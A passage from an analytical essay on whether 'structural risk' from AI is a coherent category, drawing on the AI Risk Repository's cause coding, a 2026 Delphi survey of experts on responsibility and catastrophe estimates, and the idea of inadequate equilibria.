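Kilian's account of structural risk is too broad to be informative. One example it gives of an AI-system cause is somebody using AI to design a biological weapon. The AI system does create a new danger, but a murderer who uses it is the obvious author of the harm, and an investigator would learn more from studying the murderer than from studying how AI and society influence each other.

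Harms without an author can arise in quite different ways. The 2010 stock market crash involved a feedback loop, but the jam on the country lane and the rejections by employers sharing a screening model did not need one. A five-second pause like the one in the crash would not help the rejected applicants, because they would face the same model afterward.

A category does not always need a single mechanism. Carbon monoxide and arsenic harm the body differently and need different treatments, but hospitals still find it useful to have poisoning specialists, who share some methods, such as identifying the substance and stopping the patient's exposure to it. Researchers on structural risk might similarly share methods for combining records from many companies or simulating how their systems interact. Shared methods would be a good reason to study these risks as one field, but a weaker reason to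 expect a remedy for one risk to work for another.

### How the AI Risk Repository codes causes

If structural risks formed a natural group, one might expect people who sort AI risks by cause to give them similar codes. For the AI Risk Repository, the largest attempt at such sorting, Slattery and colleagues coded each risk by whether its source presented it as caused by humans or by AI, whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Each question also allowed the answer "other".

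The table combines their published percentages for the stages of deployment. It leaves out combinations that made up less than 2 per cent of the database, so the figures add up to 95 per cent.

| Cause, as the source presented it | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 23% | 9% | 5% |
| AI systems | 8% | 20% | 12% |
| Other | 2% | 4% | 12% |

Most of the risks attributed to humans are intentional, and about half of those attributed to AI systems are unintentional. This roughly matches the familiar division into misuse and accidents. When a source does not clearly attribute a risk to humans or AI, it usually does not make the intention clear either.

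Misuse should be easy to code consistently, because the repository describes it as using AI systems for purposes such as propaganda, cyberattacks and fraud, which nearly always implies human intent. One exception is an autonomous weapon that malfunctions and attacks the wrong people. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that nobody may have intended this, but they usually put such weapons under misuse because somebody chose to deploy them.

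Risks from interaction between AI systems should be spread much more widely across the coding categories. The repository's description of multi-agent risks covers conflict, collusion, cascading failures, selection pressures, new security weaknesses and a lack of trust. A coder might reasonably decide that AI systems intended to collude, that they caused a cascade without intending it, and that a lack of trust had no clear cause, intended or unintended.

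Scatter across the repository's categories would be weak evidence that multi-agent risks have nothing in common. Sorting a violin, a harp and a banjo by colour and weight would separate them, although all three make sound with vibrating strings. The repository's questions may be similarly unsuited to grouping risks that arise from interaction. Slattery and colleagues developed them from Yampolskiy's 2016 classification, which had no category for such harms. They also coded a risk as "other" if it fitted more than one answer or was vaguely described.

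The consistent coding of misuse risks as intentional is also weak evidence that misuse is a genuine category, because intention is part of its definition. Even an arbitrary category, such as risks that occur on Tuesdays, would be coded consistently for the feature that defines it.

The coders recorded how each source presented a risk, without judging whether the source was right. If one writer blames a price war between programs on the programs and another blames the shopkeepers, the same risk gets two different codes. Only one person coded each risk, though coders discussed some cases with the team, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes. Variation in the codes could therefore come from the risks, the sources or the coders. A better test would give the same descriptions to several people who had never met, let them name interaction as a cause, and measure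 how often they agreed.

The repository also sorts risks by the kind of harm, again without a group for structural risks. It puts multi-agent risks under failures of AI systems, puts competition and weak governance under social and economic harms, and puts the loss of human autonomy under problems of human-computer interaction. This shows only that people can build a comprehensive classification without a structural category, since Slattery and colleagues were not trying to group these risks by mechanism.

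### Who experts think should act

Members of the same team later asked experts who should deal with each of the repository's 24 kinds of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others'. The study included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

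The experts rated the responsibility of seven groups on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One expert argued that such people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

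These answers are useful to a government, but they do little to support a separate structural category. The experts assigned primary responsibility to the same two groups for misuse, misalignment and social harms. If structural risks needed a different kind of actor to manage them, the ratings might have differed more. However, the questionnaire tested this imprecisely, because a single rating covered who ought to act, who can act and who contributes to the harm. A regulator that could end a safety race but did nothing to cause it might get the same score as a company that started it.

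Saeri and colleagues agree with Krueger that developers' good intentions are not enough. A company that slows down to make its system safer bears the burden itself, while the benefits go to everyone. They warn of an "accountability sink", where so many parties share a responsibility that nobody acts on it. To avoid this, they recommend that developers and governments keep the main responsibility and that others add protection. But competition can weaken both groups at once, since a company in a race has a motive to lobby for weaker rules and to cut its own safety work.

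The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate for if the world carries on as before and another for if organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows four risks, with relative reductions calculated from the published figures.

| Risk | Chance if nothing changes | Chance with pragmatic efforts | Relative reduction |
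|---|---|---|---|
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |

Competition and the concentration of power are both plausible structural risks, but they are at opposite ends of this table. The experts expected ordinary efforts to reduce the danger from competition more than that from weapons, which people use deliberately. They were more pessimistic about the concentration of power, partly because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it and can use those profits to stay ahead. Saeri and colleagues conclude that competition policy and labour protections are more relevant to such problems than technical safeguards in models.

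These numbers are rough because they average the personal beliefs of people who chose to specialise in AI risk, and each expert may have imagined a different set of policies. The study didn't cover which remedies would work, but it doesn't support the idea that all structural risks are especially hard to reduce.

The experts agreed less about groups in the middle of the scale. For example, they disagreed over whether companies that supply computing power or data should be responsible for multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues consider this mainly a disagreement about values, because it depends on how much responsibility people assign to distant causes. More data about how AI systems interact would not settle it.

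### Structure as a perspective

Clarke and Whittlestone suggest avoiding the question of which risks are structural. Like Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they treat structure mainly as a perspective on any risk. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, just as it makes no sense to ask what share of a country's problems is economic if every problem has an economic side. One can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk. Krueger recommends their post as a primer, but also claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, which is the sort of claim Clarke and Whittlestone say the perspective rules out.

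In the example of the five firms beside the river, the more useful question is which change would most reduce the risk to the fish. When tank water was expensive, one firm's restraint hardly reduced that risk. If a subsidy made tank water cheap enough to lower every firm's chance of using the river from 90 to 50 per cent, the risk would fall from 99 to 50 per cent. The subsidy would do more good whether or not the risk counts as structural.

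Treating structural risk as a perspective gives good guidance on remedies without requiring a boundary around the category. However, it makes nobody responsible for addressing the risks. A company can assign one team to misuse and another to misalignment, but a perspective that everyone should take is easy to neglect. Shah and colleagues could leave structural risks to others only because they treated them as a separate area, which at least showed readers what work remained.

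A narrower category might keep the advantages of both approaches. Another commenter on Krueger's post suggested Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "inadequate equilibrium". In an equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, and it is inadequate if the result is much worse than people could achieve together. The four companies that skip their safety tests are in such an equilibrium, as are the Production Web boards that keep cutting back their meetings. Krueger rejected the term as too specific and too jargon-heavy.

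This category has the advantage of being specific, with a positive definition and a mechanism that all its members share. Investigators could often agree on whether a case belonged by estimating what each party would gain or lose by stopping alone. The remedy would be to change those gains and losses or help the parties act together. The category would overlap with misuse, because rival gangs of fraudsters can also be stuck in a destructive competition, but the same remedies might work on them.

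The category would leave out some harms that people now call structural, such as the 2010 flash crash. Waddell & Reed would probably have got a better price by selling more slowly, so its sale was not an equilibrium that only new rules could break. Structural risk, as people now use the term, is mostly a residual category, but it contains at least one genuine kind of problem. An agency that concentrated on that kind would have a clear job and could leave flash crashes to the exchanges and regulators who already know how to halt trading.
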